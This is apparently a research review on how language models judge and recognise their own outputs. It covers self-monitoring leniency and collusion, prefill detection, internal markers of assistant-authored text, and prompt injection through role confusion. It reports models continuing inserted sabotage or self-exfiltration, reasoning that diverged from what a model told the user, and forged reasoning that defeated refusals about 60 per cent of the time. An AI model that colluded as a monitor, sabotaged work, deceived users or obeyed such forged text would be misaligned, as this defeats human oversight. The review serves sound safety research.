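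A fresh conversation removes the assistant label, but it may not make the reviewer much better at finding mistakes. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and asked the same model to find them. Reviews in a fresh conversation had an F1 score of 28.6 per cent, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7 per cent, significantly worse than the fresh one.

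The comparison with a single review depends on one disputed set of results. Song excluded a run of the single review because 92 per cent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been genuine model output. With that run included, the fresh conversation would have had a significant lead.

This experiment is also a weak test of self-attribution bias. Claude wrote the original texts, but the errors were planted, so the reviewer was looking for mistakes it had not made. The errors, which matter most for this test, were therefore off-policy, and the results on patches suggest that the bias should be small in that case.

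Using a different model is another option. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song gave the same material to GPT-5.4, which did not do significantly better than Claude in a fresh conversation. But of the errors that at least one of the two models found, both found only 41.2 per cent. One review by each model found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two fresh reviews by Claude. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

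Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple, and they did not study agents that act over many turns or software that shortens old parts of a transcript to save space. They had limited evidence from cases where a model chose to do something seriously harmful, so the size of the bias in those cases is uncertain. Some tests may understate the bias, because the computer-use scenarios contain actions that the models might have recognised as someone else's, and some of the same-turn tests used output from a model that had not expected to rate its own work.

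### Leniency that looks like collusion

A lenient monitor can look like a colluding one from the outside. In both cases, an agent does something harmful, and the same model reviews the action and reports that it is safe. But a colluding monitor hides the danger to protect a goal it shares with the agent.

These results can be explained without assuming that the model is scheming. The bias affects ratings of ordinary bug fixes, where the model has nothing to gain from hiding a failure, and Khullar and colleagues consider the models in their study very unlikely to be scheming. They conclude that developers who have ruled out scheming still need to test for this kind of failure, and that finding a monitor lenient toward its own model does not prove that it is scheming.

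Reviewing the action in a fresh conversation can help to distinguish leniency caused by the assistant turn from deliberate collusion. The first kind should mostly disappear there, as it did with the patches. A monitor deliberately protecting copies of itself would have a reason to stay lenient wherever it recognised its own model's work. The test can miss collusion, because models are poor at recognising a single text as their own, and a colluding monitor that failed to recognise the action would look honest.

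## Whether models notice altered messages of their own

Some of the monitoring tests put another source's action in the monitor's assistant turn and treated it as the monitor's own. These tests work only if the monitor also treats the action as its own. Prefill awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone else supplied or edited text in its assistant turns.

Prefilling is routine in research. Safety testers use it to start a model on a harmful answer and see whether it continues, or to place it partway through an agent's misconduct, which may rarely occur in ordinary runs. They also replay one model's transcripts with another model. Some safety schemes for agents that are not fully trusted edit or replace part of an agent's output before it continues. All of these methods could give misleading results if the model notices that the text is not its own.

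### Harmless preferences

The largest study of this is *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), some of whom are from UK AISI. A model that refuses to continue a harmful passage may only be objecting to the harm, rather than noticing that it didn't write the passage, so the researchers used trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote about 1,500 of these questions and seven rewordings of each. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

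The researchers then inserted a passage that argued for the option the model did not prefer. The passage was unfinished reasoning, the first 25 or so words of the answer, or a complete earlier answer followed by the user asking for one final choice.

Detection means saying that the text is foreign. After the model had finished, the researchers asked whether anyone had inserted any of its text, and it had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. Resistance means that the model's final choice departs from the inserted passage, whether or not the model remarks on it. The results for Opus 4.5 were:

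| Place of the inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

So Opus often returned to its own preference without disowning the inserted text, or did the reverse. When the passage opened its answer, Opus usually went along with it, even in cases where it later called the text foreign. When the passage was an earlier turn, Opus switched back to its own preference only about a third of the time, and when it did, it usually still claimed the earlier answer as its own. In one example, the inserted turn favoured a manicured lawn. Opus then chose a wildflower garden and said that its "first answer" had leaned towards convention.

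Opus never flagged an untouched answer. A model that always replied "me" would have no false alarms either, so Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of its own text that the model claims + share of inserted text that it disowns)

The average is (100 + 35) / 2, or 67.5 per cent, for text at the start of the answer, and (100 + 9) / 2, or 54.5 per cent, for an earlier turn. The published range is 55 to 68. A model that gives the same reply every time scores 50, so Opus's scores look close to guessing, but its only errors were claiming text that wasn't its own. In this test, Opus was therefore reliable when it said it had not written something, but its claims of authorship were weak evidence.

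The wording of the question made a large difference. For earlier turns, balanced accuracy rose to about 70 per cent when the question explained how prefilling works or when Opus could reason before replying. A plainer question that didn't mention the possibility of an attack gave lower scores than the standard one in every case. When Opus could reason before replying, it detected 95 per cent of the inserted reasoning, with balanced accuracy of 96 per cent.

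Opus's explanations for these detections are less informative than they look. In 97 per cent of its explanations for inserted reasoning, Opus cited odd structure, mainly a visible tag that opens a "thinking" passage and that Opus rarely writes in reply to a casual question. But the untouched answers that the paper prints for this test contain the same tag, so Opus probably didn't use it to tell altered answers from untouched ones. The model may have noticed something else and named the tag as a plausible reason.

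### Style and preference

In these main tests, the model under test had written the inserted passages itself, in a separate conversation where the researchers asked it to argue for one side. The correct reply was still "not me", even though the same model had written the text. The passages were probably closer in style to the model's own answers than most prefills are.

To test the effect of style, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the passages while keeping the argument. The rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A factor of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 25 per cent to about 61 per cent. Whether the passage argued for or against the model's preference mattered much less, with a factor of about 1.7 for Opus. For Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, rewording had no effect on the detection rate,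 but a clash with its preference multiplied the odds by 3.7.

Resistance showed the opposite pattern. A clash with the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32 in all eight models, and rewording made little consistent difference. Part of this effect follows from the definition of resistance, because resisting a passage that the model agrees with would mean giving up its own preference. Still, a return to the usual answer is poor evidence that a model has noticed an insertion, because the model may just have a strong preference.

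The researchers also tried to make the insertions less noticeable by showing the writing model five of its own natural answers as examples. Opus's detection rates fell from 34, 35 and 9 per cent to 6, 0 and 0. Sonnet 4.5's rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89 to 4 per cent. When the change was much more obvious, with passages turned into pirate dialect, Sonnet denied writing nearly every one, while DeepSeek V3 claimed nearly all of its 2,076 pirate answers as its own.

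On more serious questions, about ethics and whether the model would seek power, Opus resisted inserted reasoning 87 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertions fell from 67 to 53 per cent. It attributed the inserted reasoning to a leading question or its own overthinking, and almost never suggested that someone else had written it.

### Agents' transcripts

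Wang and colleagues then used transcripts closer to real safety tests. They took 500 synthetic transcripts of agents doing things like stealing model weights or sabotaging research, cut each one off near the end, and had models continue it. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier turns in 88 per cent of cases. However, the researchers had no transcripts in which Opus had really misbehaved like this, so they couldn't measure false alarms or rule out that Opus would disown any misbehaviour, including its own.

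For harmless work they could make that comparison. Six models produced transcripts of coding tasks, other agent tasks and ordinary chats, and the researchers asked each model whether it had written the assistant turns. They left out other Claude models' transcripts when questioning a Claude model. These are some of the balanced accuracies:

| Model | Coding, plain question | Coding, detailed question | Chat, plain question | Chat, detailed question |
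|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 86.3% | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 72.9% |

Opus 4.5 appeared to recognise its own code but not its own conversation, and GPT-5.2 showed the reverse, which is hard to explain if these models can recognise their own work. Letting Opus 4.5 reason first lowered its coding score to 52.2 per cent, although it had helped a lot with the preference questions.

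Wang and colleagues found that models were using two clues instead, one of which was whether the work had succeeded. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a coding transcript if the bug fix had worked. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Davidson and colleagues had found that models similarly confused quality with authorship in short answers. Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned nearly every coding transcript, including most of its own successes.

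The other clue was a tag that Inspect, UK AISI's testing framework, added by accident. Inspect stored an identifier with each message from GPT-5.2. When it reloaded a transcript and sent it to certain other models, it put the identifier in a tag at the end of the message. The tag appeared in the raw request but not in the viewer that the researchers used to read transcripts. Opus 4.5 could see it and sometimes cited it as proof that the message was not its own. Leaving the tag in shifted Opus's answers by 24 percentage points on chats, and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on coding.

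Someone unfamiliar with both models could use either clue, so a correct "not me" answer may show only that the model detected something odd in the transcript.

A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers took 198 conversations from public collections, replaced one assistant turn in each, and asked 14 models how likely it was that the turn came from a different source. Opus 4.6 scored highest, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, so it usually found the replacements less suspicious than the originals. The tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so this measures how well a model notices a change of voice. When the researchers asked the models only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 per cent of its replies. Africa, Souly and colleagues had already called the ability shallow and rarely spontaneous in *Prefill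 awareness*, an earlier post on the project.

### Checking an answer against an earlier intention

Lindsey's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* are better evidence that a model can use something other than the visible text. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had said that word on purpose or by accident. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

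Next, he added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it read the sentence, before the prefilled answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its intended answer and made up a reason for having thought of it. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the model had computed before the answer.

Lindsey ran several controls over 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone did not make the model more accepting of the prefilled answer. Adding the right pattern after that answer, during the follow-up question, also failed to produce the effect. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the pattern had not overwritten what it was reading.

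G. and Lindsey's later swap of stored results in Llama fits this well. As in that experiment, the model need not have remembered a finished plan. The planted pattern may have changed the model's estimate of which words suited the sentence, so that "bread" became suitable. Lindsey allows for a range of mechanisms between recomputing the likely answer and looking up an earlier intention.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models. It peaked in a different part of the network from the other forms of introspection that Lindsey tested, which suggests that a model good at one form may not be good at the others. A single out-of-place word is also an easy case, and a model would have much less reason to object to a prefilled tool call that it might well have made itself.

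### Disowning harmful answers

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models Lindsey's question after a prefill designed to get a harmful answer. This kind of attack can work because a model tends to continue an answer that has already begun, and its safety training affects the first few words most. When the prefill had changed whether a model refused, the models said they had meant the prefilled answer 25.3 per cent of the time on average.

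Some models claim nearly every answer as their own, so Nguyen and colleagues subtract the rate at which a model claims prefilled answers from the rate at which it claims its ordinary ones. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74.1 points, claiming about 87 per cent of its ordinary answers and 12.7 per cent of the prefilled ones. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small, zero or negative gaps.

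The ordinary answer to a harmful request is usually a refusal, so a model can do well on this test by standing by refusals and disowning harmful text, whoever wrote it. The result may therefore be less strong than it looks beside Opus's 9 to 35 per cent. The models' explanations suggest that they did this. Llama models mostly cited their policies, and Gemma models mostly cited a failure of their safety protocols.

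To test this, the researchers edited the weights of six models to remove an internal pattern linked to refusing. The gap shrank to within 6 points of zero in all six. Removing a random pattern also narrowed the gap in four of the models, so some of the effect may come from general disruption. In Gemma-3-27B, however, removing the refusal pattern left a gap of 2.4 points, while removing random patterns left an average gap of 17.6. With harmless prefills, the gap vanished in the Qwen models, as it should if they react only to harm, but it remained in the larger Gemma models.

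The answers also depended on the question. When the researchers asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not anyone had. So Qwen3-14B would usually deny both that it had meant an answer and that anyone had tampered with it.

Training improved the answers to the first question in every model the researchers trained that had at least 8 billion parameters. The improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering. Training also made most of the models more likely to go along with a harmful prefill, by as much as 28.6 points in Gemma-3-27B. Nguyen and colleagues recommend independently checking a model's output instead of relying on the model's own report.

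### Edited reasoning and swapped words

Developers may also want to edit an agent's reasoning, for example to remove an unsafe step. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They changed the reasoning in half of the cases and warned the models of possible changes. The models' accuracy in detecting whether their reasoning had been changed was mostly only a little above 50 per cent, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of it or replaced all of it with another model's. Without the warning, accuracy was no better than chance.

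The models were also about as good at spotting changes in other models' reasoning as in their own. When told that someone had added an irrelevant step, they often found it, with success rates of 42.5 to 89.5 per cent on general-knowledge questions. They almost never found where a step had been paraphrased or removed. This suggests that they were looking for bad reasoning rather than reasoning unlike their own.

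In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered the answers of 19 open models as they wrote them. Software replaced each "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. All 19 models assigned lower probability to the next few words than to those in an undisturbed answer, but in fewer than one reply in a thousand they stated that a word had been substituted.

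Between 1 and 46 per cent of replies, depending on the model, mentioned that a word was out of place, usually with an innocent explanation such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. One Qwen model wrote "Rowboat" after saying how many days are in a week, then apologised and explained what it had meant to say.

The test makes it unusually hard for a model to report the tampering correctly. Nobody asked the models about tampering, and if a model had tried to name the missing word, "the", the test would have replaced that too. The false explanations are still a problem for anyone who relies on a model's account of its own transcript, because a model that takes responsibility for an inserted word could do the same for an inserted command.

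### Consequences for testing

A test that starts a model in the middle of misconduct is meant to show whether the model would continue misconduct it had started itself. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue copying itself to an outside server once it believed it had begun. But a model that recognises that it didn't take the first steps may stop where it would otherwise have continued, which would make it look safer than it is.

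The UK AI Security Institute has run this kind of test on newer models, using transcripts of agents sabotaging safety research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent, and a preview version of Opus 4.7 in none. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match what it told the user. The institute also measured prefill awareness, and found that the Opus 4.7 preview was unusually likely to remark unprompted that it might be in a test. The Opus 4.7 preview could have scored zero because it won't sabotage research, or partly because it didn't think the situation was real.

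Asking a model afterwards whether it wrote the transcript does not reliably show whether it noticed the alteration. Opus 4.5's detection rate for inserted reasoning ranged from about a third to 95 per cent depending on the question, and it often changed course while still claiming to have written the text. Wang and colleagues therefore advise testers to report detection and resistance separately and to make prefills more realistic. Testers also need to check the raw requests, because a transcript that looks normal on screen may contain a tag that reveals the alteration.

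Warning the model in advance also affects measurements of its awareness. A warning raised Opus's detection rate by 24 to 28 points and its resistance by 17 to 45 points. When the conversation included earlier turns, the warning also raised the false-alarm rate for resistance on unaltered conversations from 1 per cent to 12 per cent.

The same problem affects tests of self-monitoring that place another model's action in the assistant turn, because a monitor that does not treat the action as its own has less reason to judge it leniently. Even a test that uses the monitor's own recorded actions can go wrong if the software adds something when it reloads them.

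## How models mark their own messages internally

Prefills and reloaded transcripts can put text the model never wrote under the assistant label, so tests that use them depend on how the model responds to the label itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated that response in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* by changing only a text's label and measuring what changed inside the model.

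### One text under three labels

The study uses 150 bland descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens each. One begins "Ledger page Qingwu 1 lists three entries" and then describes the page's layout. None contains "I", "you", an instruction or the name of a role.

The researchers put the ledger text in an assistant, user, or system message, followed each time by the same user turn. The ledger text opens the conversation in the main version of the test and answers a user's request for a short description in a second version. Ye and colleagues had earlier put web text inside different role labels in a similar way, to train classifiers to identify a passage's role from a model's internal activity.

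The researchers prepared the texts in advance and used them for every model, so no model had written the text it saw under the assistant label.

### Content plus a mark

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer it has a list of thousands of numbers for every token, which researchers call its internal representation or state. Later layers work from these numbers. Li and colleagues describe a state as a sum:

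h = c + u + error

Here h is the state for one token at one layer. The content, c, depends on the words and the processing under way, and is the same under all three labels. The mark, u, which the researchers call the self-index, is present only under the assistant label. The error covers everything else, including any difference between user and system messages.

Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the ledger text produced (4, 1) when labeled as a user message, (4, 2) as a system message and (4, 6) as an assistant message. The content would be (4, 1), the mark for assistant messages would add 5 to the second number, and the 1 that the system label adds would count as error.

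### Three measures of one difference

If the equation is right, the user and system versions of a text should lie close together, with the assistant version further away. The first measure compares the distances D between the three versions:

R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

In the example, the distances are 1, 5 and 4, so R is 1 / 4.5, or about 0.22. The researchers calculate the same ratio for the user version (1.33) and the system version (2). A layer carries the mark if the assistant's ratio is the smallest in at least 80 per cent of the 75 texts held back for testing. The assistant's ratio is the smallest whenever the user and system versions are the closest pair, so a text can pass by a small margin. A model carries the mark if any layer after the first third does, either on the message itself or at the point where the model starts to answer.

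The second measure compares the model's next-token predictions on the ledger text under the different labels. For small differences, the divergence between two sets of predictions is about ½ δᵀFδ, where δ is the difference between the last-layer states and F describes how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction. Because the divergence grows with the square of δ, the assistant version's divergence from the others, divided by the divergence between the user and system versions, should be about 1/R², or roughly 20 in the example. Across the 25 models, the order of the measured ratios almost matched the predicted order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The ratios grew with an exponent of 1.57 instead of the predicted 2, though the margin of error includes 2.

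The label comes before the text, so the third measure tracks whether the difference it makes fades as the model reads on. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, the difference between the assistant version and the others kept 99 per cent of its size from the first third of the message to the last. The difference between the user and system versions kept 50 per cent. For comparison, changing one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital's" to "school's", made a difference that kept 39 per cent of its size.

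All three measures reflect the same underlying difference, so they aren't independent evidence. But they do show that the difference is large enough to affect the model's predictions when nobody has asked it about authorship.

### Carrying the mark and using it

Thirteen of the 25 models had the mark. It appeared at all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers then asked each model whether it, the user or the system had written a message. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", the option for the assistant, with a probability of 0.77 when the message had the assistant label and at most 0.07 when it had a different label.

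Seven models passed the study's test for recognising messages labelled as their own, and all seven had the mark. Twelve neither passed nor had the mark. Another six had the mark but did not pass. GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, had it at all 40 layers, but when it answered without written reasoning, it gave "you" a probability of 0.55 for assistant messages and 0.54 for others.

The test is lenient. A model passes if it answers "you" 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the other kinds. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97 per cent of assistant messages, GLM-5.3-Flash for 46 per cent and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B for 17 per cent.

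All seven models that passed were among the thirteen with the mark. If passing and having the mark were unrelated, the chance of this would be C(13, 7) / C(25, 7), or about 0.004. This calculation treats the models as independent, although several come from the same developer. The split also depends on where the researchers drew the lines, since both the mark and recognition look like matters of degree. Moonlight-16B-A3B counts as a model without the mark, yet it gave "you" a higher probability for the assistant version of 136 of the 150 texts. The gap between its averages, 0.66 and 0.59, was just under the required size. With a threshold of 70 per cent of texts instead of 80, Moonlight would count as having the mark.

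The form of the conversation also matters. Gemma-4-31B neither marked nor recognised assistant messages when they opened the conversation, where they don't normally appear, but it did both when they answered a user's request. In that second version, five of 17 models recognised assistant messages, and again all of them had the mark.

### Removing and installing the mark

To test whether models use the mark, Li and colleagues edited the internal states of six models, one both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default character of chat models, notes that models represent many concepts as directions of this kind.

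The edit changes a state x only along those directions:

x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

B holds the eight directions, and y is the state at the same place when the same text has the other label. In the two-number example, removing the mark turns (4, 6) into (4, 1), and installing it turns (4, 1) into (4, 6). These are some of the results, where 100 per cent means that the edit closed the whole gap between the rates of "you" for assistant and user messages:

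| Model | "You" for assistant message | "You" for user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation | Gap closed by removal along random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |
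| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |

Removal worked in every model, bringing the rate of "you" down to 0.07 or less. Installation was less reliable. In GLM-5.3-Flash it closed only 9 per cent of the gap, or 21 per cent with 64 directions per layer. Random directions, used to check whether any similar disturbance would have the same effect, did almost nothing in the Qwen and gpt-oss models. They had a noticeable effect in EXAONE and MiMo, so the evidence for those models is weaker.

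*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that changing part of a state can have a larger effect than replacing all of it, because the rest of the state may push the answer the other way. A figure above 100 per cent therefore doesn't mean that an edit was especially successful. Tanyel and Ayvaz mostly found such figures when researchers had trained the directions to produce a large effect, but Li and colleagues chose their directions from the states, without looking at the answers.

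An edit can also mislead by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, a problem identified in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The controls make this less likely here but don't rule it out. Exchanging the same coordinates between user and system messages raised the rate of "you" by at most 10 points in the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, so it mattered that the values came from an assistant message. The edited models could also still give the last number in the message, or the product of two unrelated numbers, correctly at least 93 per cent of the time.

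Ackerman and Panickssery had already made a small Llama model claim or deny authorship of texts by editing one internal pattern, derived from texts by different authors. The newer experiment uses identical words under every label, so its edits can't work by changing how the model represents the style.

### A game that depends on authorship

Answering a question about authorship is an unusual task, so Li and colleagues designed a game in which a model has to know who wrote a message without being asked. Under the rules in the system message, one player, the setter, thinks of a secret number and the other guesses it. The writer of a later message identifies itself as the setter. If that message has the assistant label, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead", but if it has the user label, the model should guess a number.

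Two of the six models, EXAONE and MiMo, failed at this before any edit because they usually acted as the setter no matter who had made the announcement. The other four played under one or both of two slightly different sets of rules. Under the first set, removing the mark from gpt-oss-20b's announcement cut the share of games in which it acted as the setter by 53 percentage points, and installing the mark in the user's announcement raised that share by 56 points. For gpt-oss-120b, which qualified only under the second set, removal cut the share by 100 points and installation raised it by 20. Using random directions instead changed the share by at most 2 points.

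The comparison with random directions is better evidence than the result the researchers stress, that no edit moved a model's role in the wrong direction. The edits could hardly have done so, because in the qualifying games the unedited models had always acted as the setter after their own announcement and never after the user's. Five of the 18 edits had no effect.

Removal had eliminated Qwen3.8-27B's claims of authorship, but it had no effect on the model's play without reasoning. A model can therefore stop saying that it wrote a message and still act as the writer. Qwen3.8-27B may have read its role from the role label, which the edits don't change.

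### Formatting that belongs to the label

In many models, the assistant label is more than a role name, because the template that turns a chat into tokens may also add formatting to assistant messages only. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before the text of an earlier assistant message. When the researchers left this block out and had the model answer without reasoning, the mark remained at only 9 of the 64 layers, all early, and the probability of the answer "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning, the model still answered "you" for 63 per cent of assistant messages, down from 96 per cent in the main test.

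The best-known figure in the study, 0.77, depends on an empty block. The gpt-oss models were less sensitive. When the researchers hid the two extra tokens from later processing, the rate of "you" fell from 0.77 to 0.61 in the smaller model and from 0.97 to 0.94 in the larger one. Two other models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, carry the mark without special formatting, but neither recognises assistant messages. All seven models that do recognise them have extra formatting before the text.

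This also makes it harder to tell where the mark comes from. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but don't carry the mark. Li and colleagues suggest that training a model to act as an agent may create it, since an agent has to keep its own records separate from everything else. However, the two older models' templates don't add the empty block. Without that block and without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B carried the mark on the message text at only 9 layers, similar to the older models' 6 and 13, so the formatting could explain much of the difference.

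Developers who replay transcripts should keep the template settings the same, because a setting that removes an invisible block could change whether the model treats an earlier message as its own.

### The assigned source and the true source

The study counts "you" as the correct answer for a ledger description that the model never wrote, although the same answer would be wrong in a test of prefill awareness. These experiments therefore show that some models track which source the conversation assigns to a message, which is a different ability from recognising their own style. The internal mark should appear even when software puts another writer's text in an assistant turn.

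The mark is a plausible partial cause of lenient self-monitoring, but it can't be the whole cause. A mark that depends only on the label would be the same for any patch in an assistant turn, but Khullar and colleagues found a stronger effect for a monitor's own patches than for other models'. Li and colleagues did not ask for risk ratings, so it is still unknown whether removing the mark would make a monitor stricter.

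A role label also does not always show where information came from. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) had six open models either copy a word they were given or make one up, then asked which they had done. Both kinds of word appeared in the models' own output, so a role label could not distinguish them. The models identified all the words they had made up when asked immediately, but only 38 per cent when asked after a series of other words and given no feedback.

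Some systems pass information between models without any label. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) linked two copies of a model so that one could read the other's stored processing results directly. Each copy had its own instructions on what to prioritise when choosing a delivery service. When the other copy's results overlapped with the model's own context, both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the other copy's priority as their own in about 49 per cent of answers, even though the stored text named its owner. Placing the results before that context reduced the figure to 5 per cent for Qwen but only to 43 per cent for Llama. Neither model made this mistake when the other copy sent a signed text message. Xu advises developers to track the source of shared results outside the model.

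A model's size and test scores are weak predictors of whether it carries and uses the mark. Across the 25 models, the rank correlation was 0.42 with total parameters and 0.09 with the number active for each token. For the 16 models with a published score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the correlation with that score was 0.07. Ranjan and colleagues had suggested that active parameters matter more than the total, but based this on a single model that uses only some of its parameters at a time.

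All 25 models have open weights, which the measurements and edits require. Anyone could ask a closed model about authorship or have it play the guessing game, but only its developer could look for the mark inside it. The texts are also short, and the question follows almost immediately, whereas a monitor may read hundreds of an agent's commands and tool results. Because the descriptions are so bland, the experiments did not test what a model does when a text's style suggests one source and its label another.

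## Text that imitates a trusted source

In a prompt injection, the text sounds like it came from a different source than its role label indicates. An outsider who controls a web page, an email or a code comment normally can't insert a real role label, only ordinary words. The model receives those words under a low-authority label, such as the one for tool results.

If the outsider's text imitates the user, the model could take it for a request or permission. Text that imitates the system prompt could pass for a developer's rule, which outranks the user's requests. Imitating the model's own reasoning might be the most useful to the outsider, because a model normally acts on its own conclusions without working them out again.

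A model that obeys a planted command may have mistaken the command's source, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. A model that refuses may have recognised that the command came from outside data, such as a web page, or only that it looks like a common attack. A model that recognises outside data can ignore any command in it, however it is worded, but one that has only learned what common attacks look like will miss an unfamiliar one. Ye and colleagues suspect that current defences mostly rely on recognising common attacks, because models that do almost perfectly on fixed tests still give in to people who keep adapting their attacks. They call mistaking the source "role confusion", and they looked for it in the models' internal states.

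### Measuring the role a model perceives

In real conversations, role labels and writing style go together. Text under a user label is full of questions and requests, and text under a reasoning label sounds like someone working through a problem. A probe for roles trained on these conversations could get every answer right by recognising questions, without responding to the label.

Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text for each model and put every passage under each of five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words are the same in all five versions, so only the label can help the classifier. For each token, the probe takes the model's internal state *h* at one layer and calculates a probability for each role *r*:

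P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

The probe learns the weights *w* and *b* for each role, and the sum covers all five roles. If reasoning scores 2 and the other four roles score 0, the probability of reasoning is 7.39 / (7.39 + 4), or about 65 per cent. The probabilities show which label's effect the state most resembles, not the model's own estimate of who wrote the text. Because they always add up to one, the probe divides the full probability among the roles even when a text resembles none of them.

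The first test was a short conversation about growing tomatoes, with reasoning and answers by gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probe gave the reasoning an average 85 per cent probability of being reasoning, compared with 3 per cent for the user's text and 5 per cent for the answers. When the researchers removed every label, the average for the reasoning was 83 per cent. When they put the whole conversation under a user label, it was 85 per cent, and the probability of the user role was only 2 per cent.

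So a classifier that had learned only the effect of labels responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way, and that style overrides the label when they conflict. They accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in correctly labelled conversations. That check can't distinguish a probe that follows labels from one that follows style, because labels and style agree in those conversations.

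They repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations, this time putting the text under a tool label, as in an attack on an agent. The table gives the average probabilities for text in the style of a user:

| Model | User role, under user label | Tool role, under user label | User role, under tool label | Tool role, under tool label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
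| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The label raised the probability of the tool role by 6 to 15 points, but the style always had a much larger effect. These figures probably overstate the confusion in a real attack, because here the whole conversation was under the tool label and kept its conversational form. When the researchers planted a command in a web page, the average probability was 51 per cent for the user role and 33 per cent for the tool role.

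The probability assigned to the system role depended more on a text's position than on its style. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the stream had a system probability close to 100 per cent even without a label, while a real system message placed 100 tokens in had a probability of about 5 per cent. A false system message in a tool result usually appears late in the stream, so its position shouldn't raise its system probability.

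### From perceived role to successful attacks

Ye and colleagues then tested whether confusion about roles goes with obedience. They added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests and sent them to six OpenAI models from 2025, which refused nearly all such requests without it. The forged reasoning succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. Absurd justifications worked 60 per cent of the time and plausible ones 63 per cent, which suggests that the models weren't weighing the argument as they would an outsider's claim.

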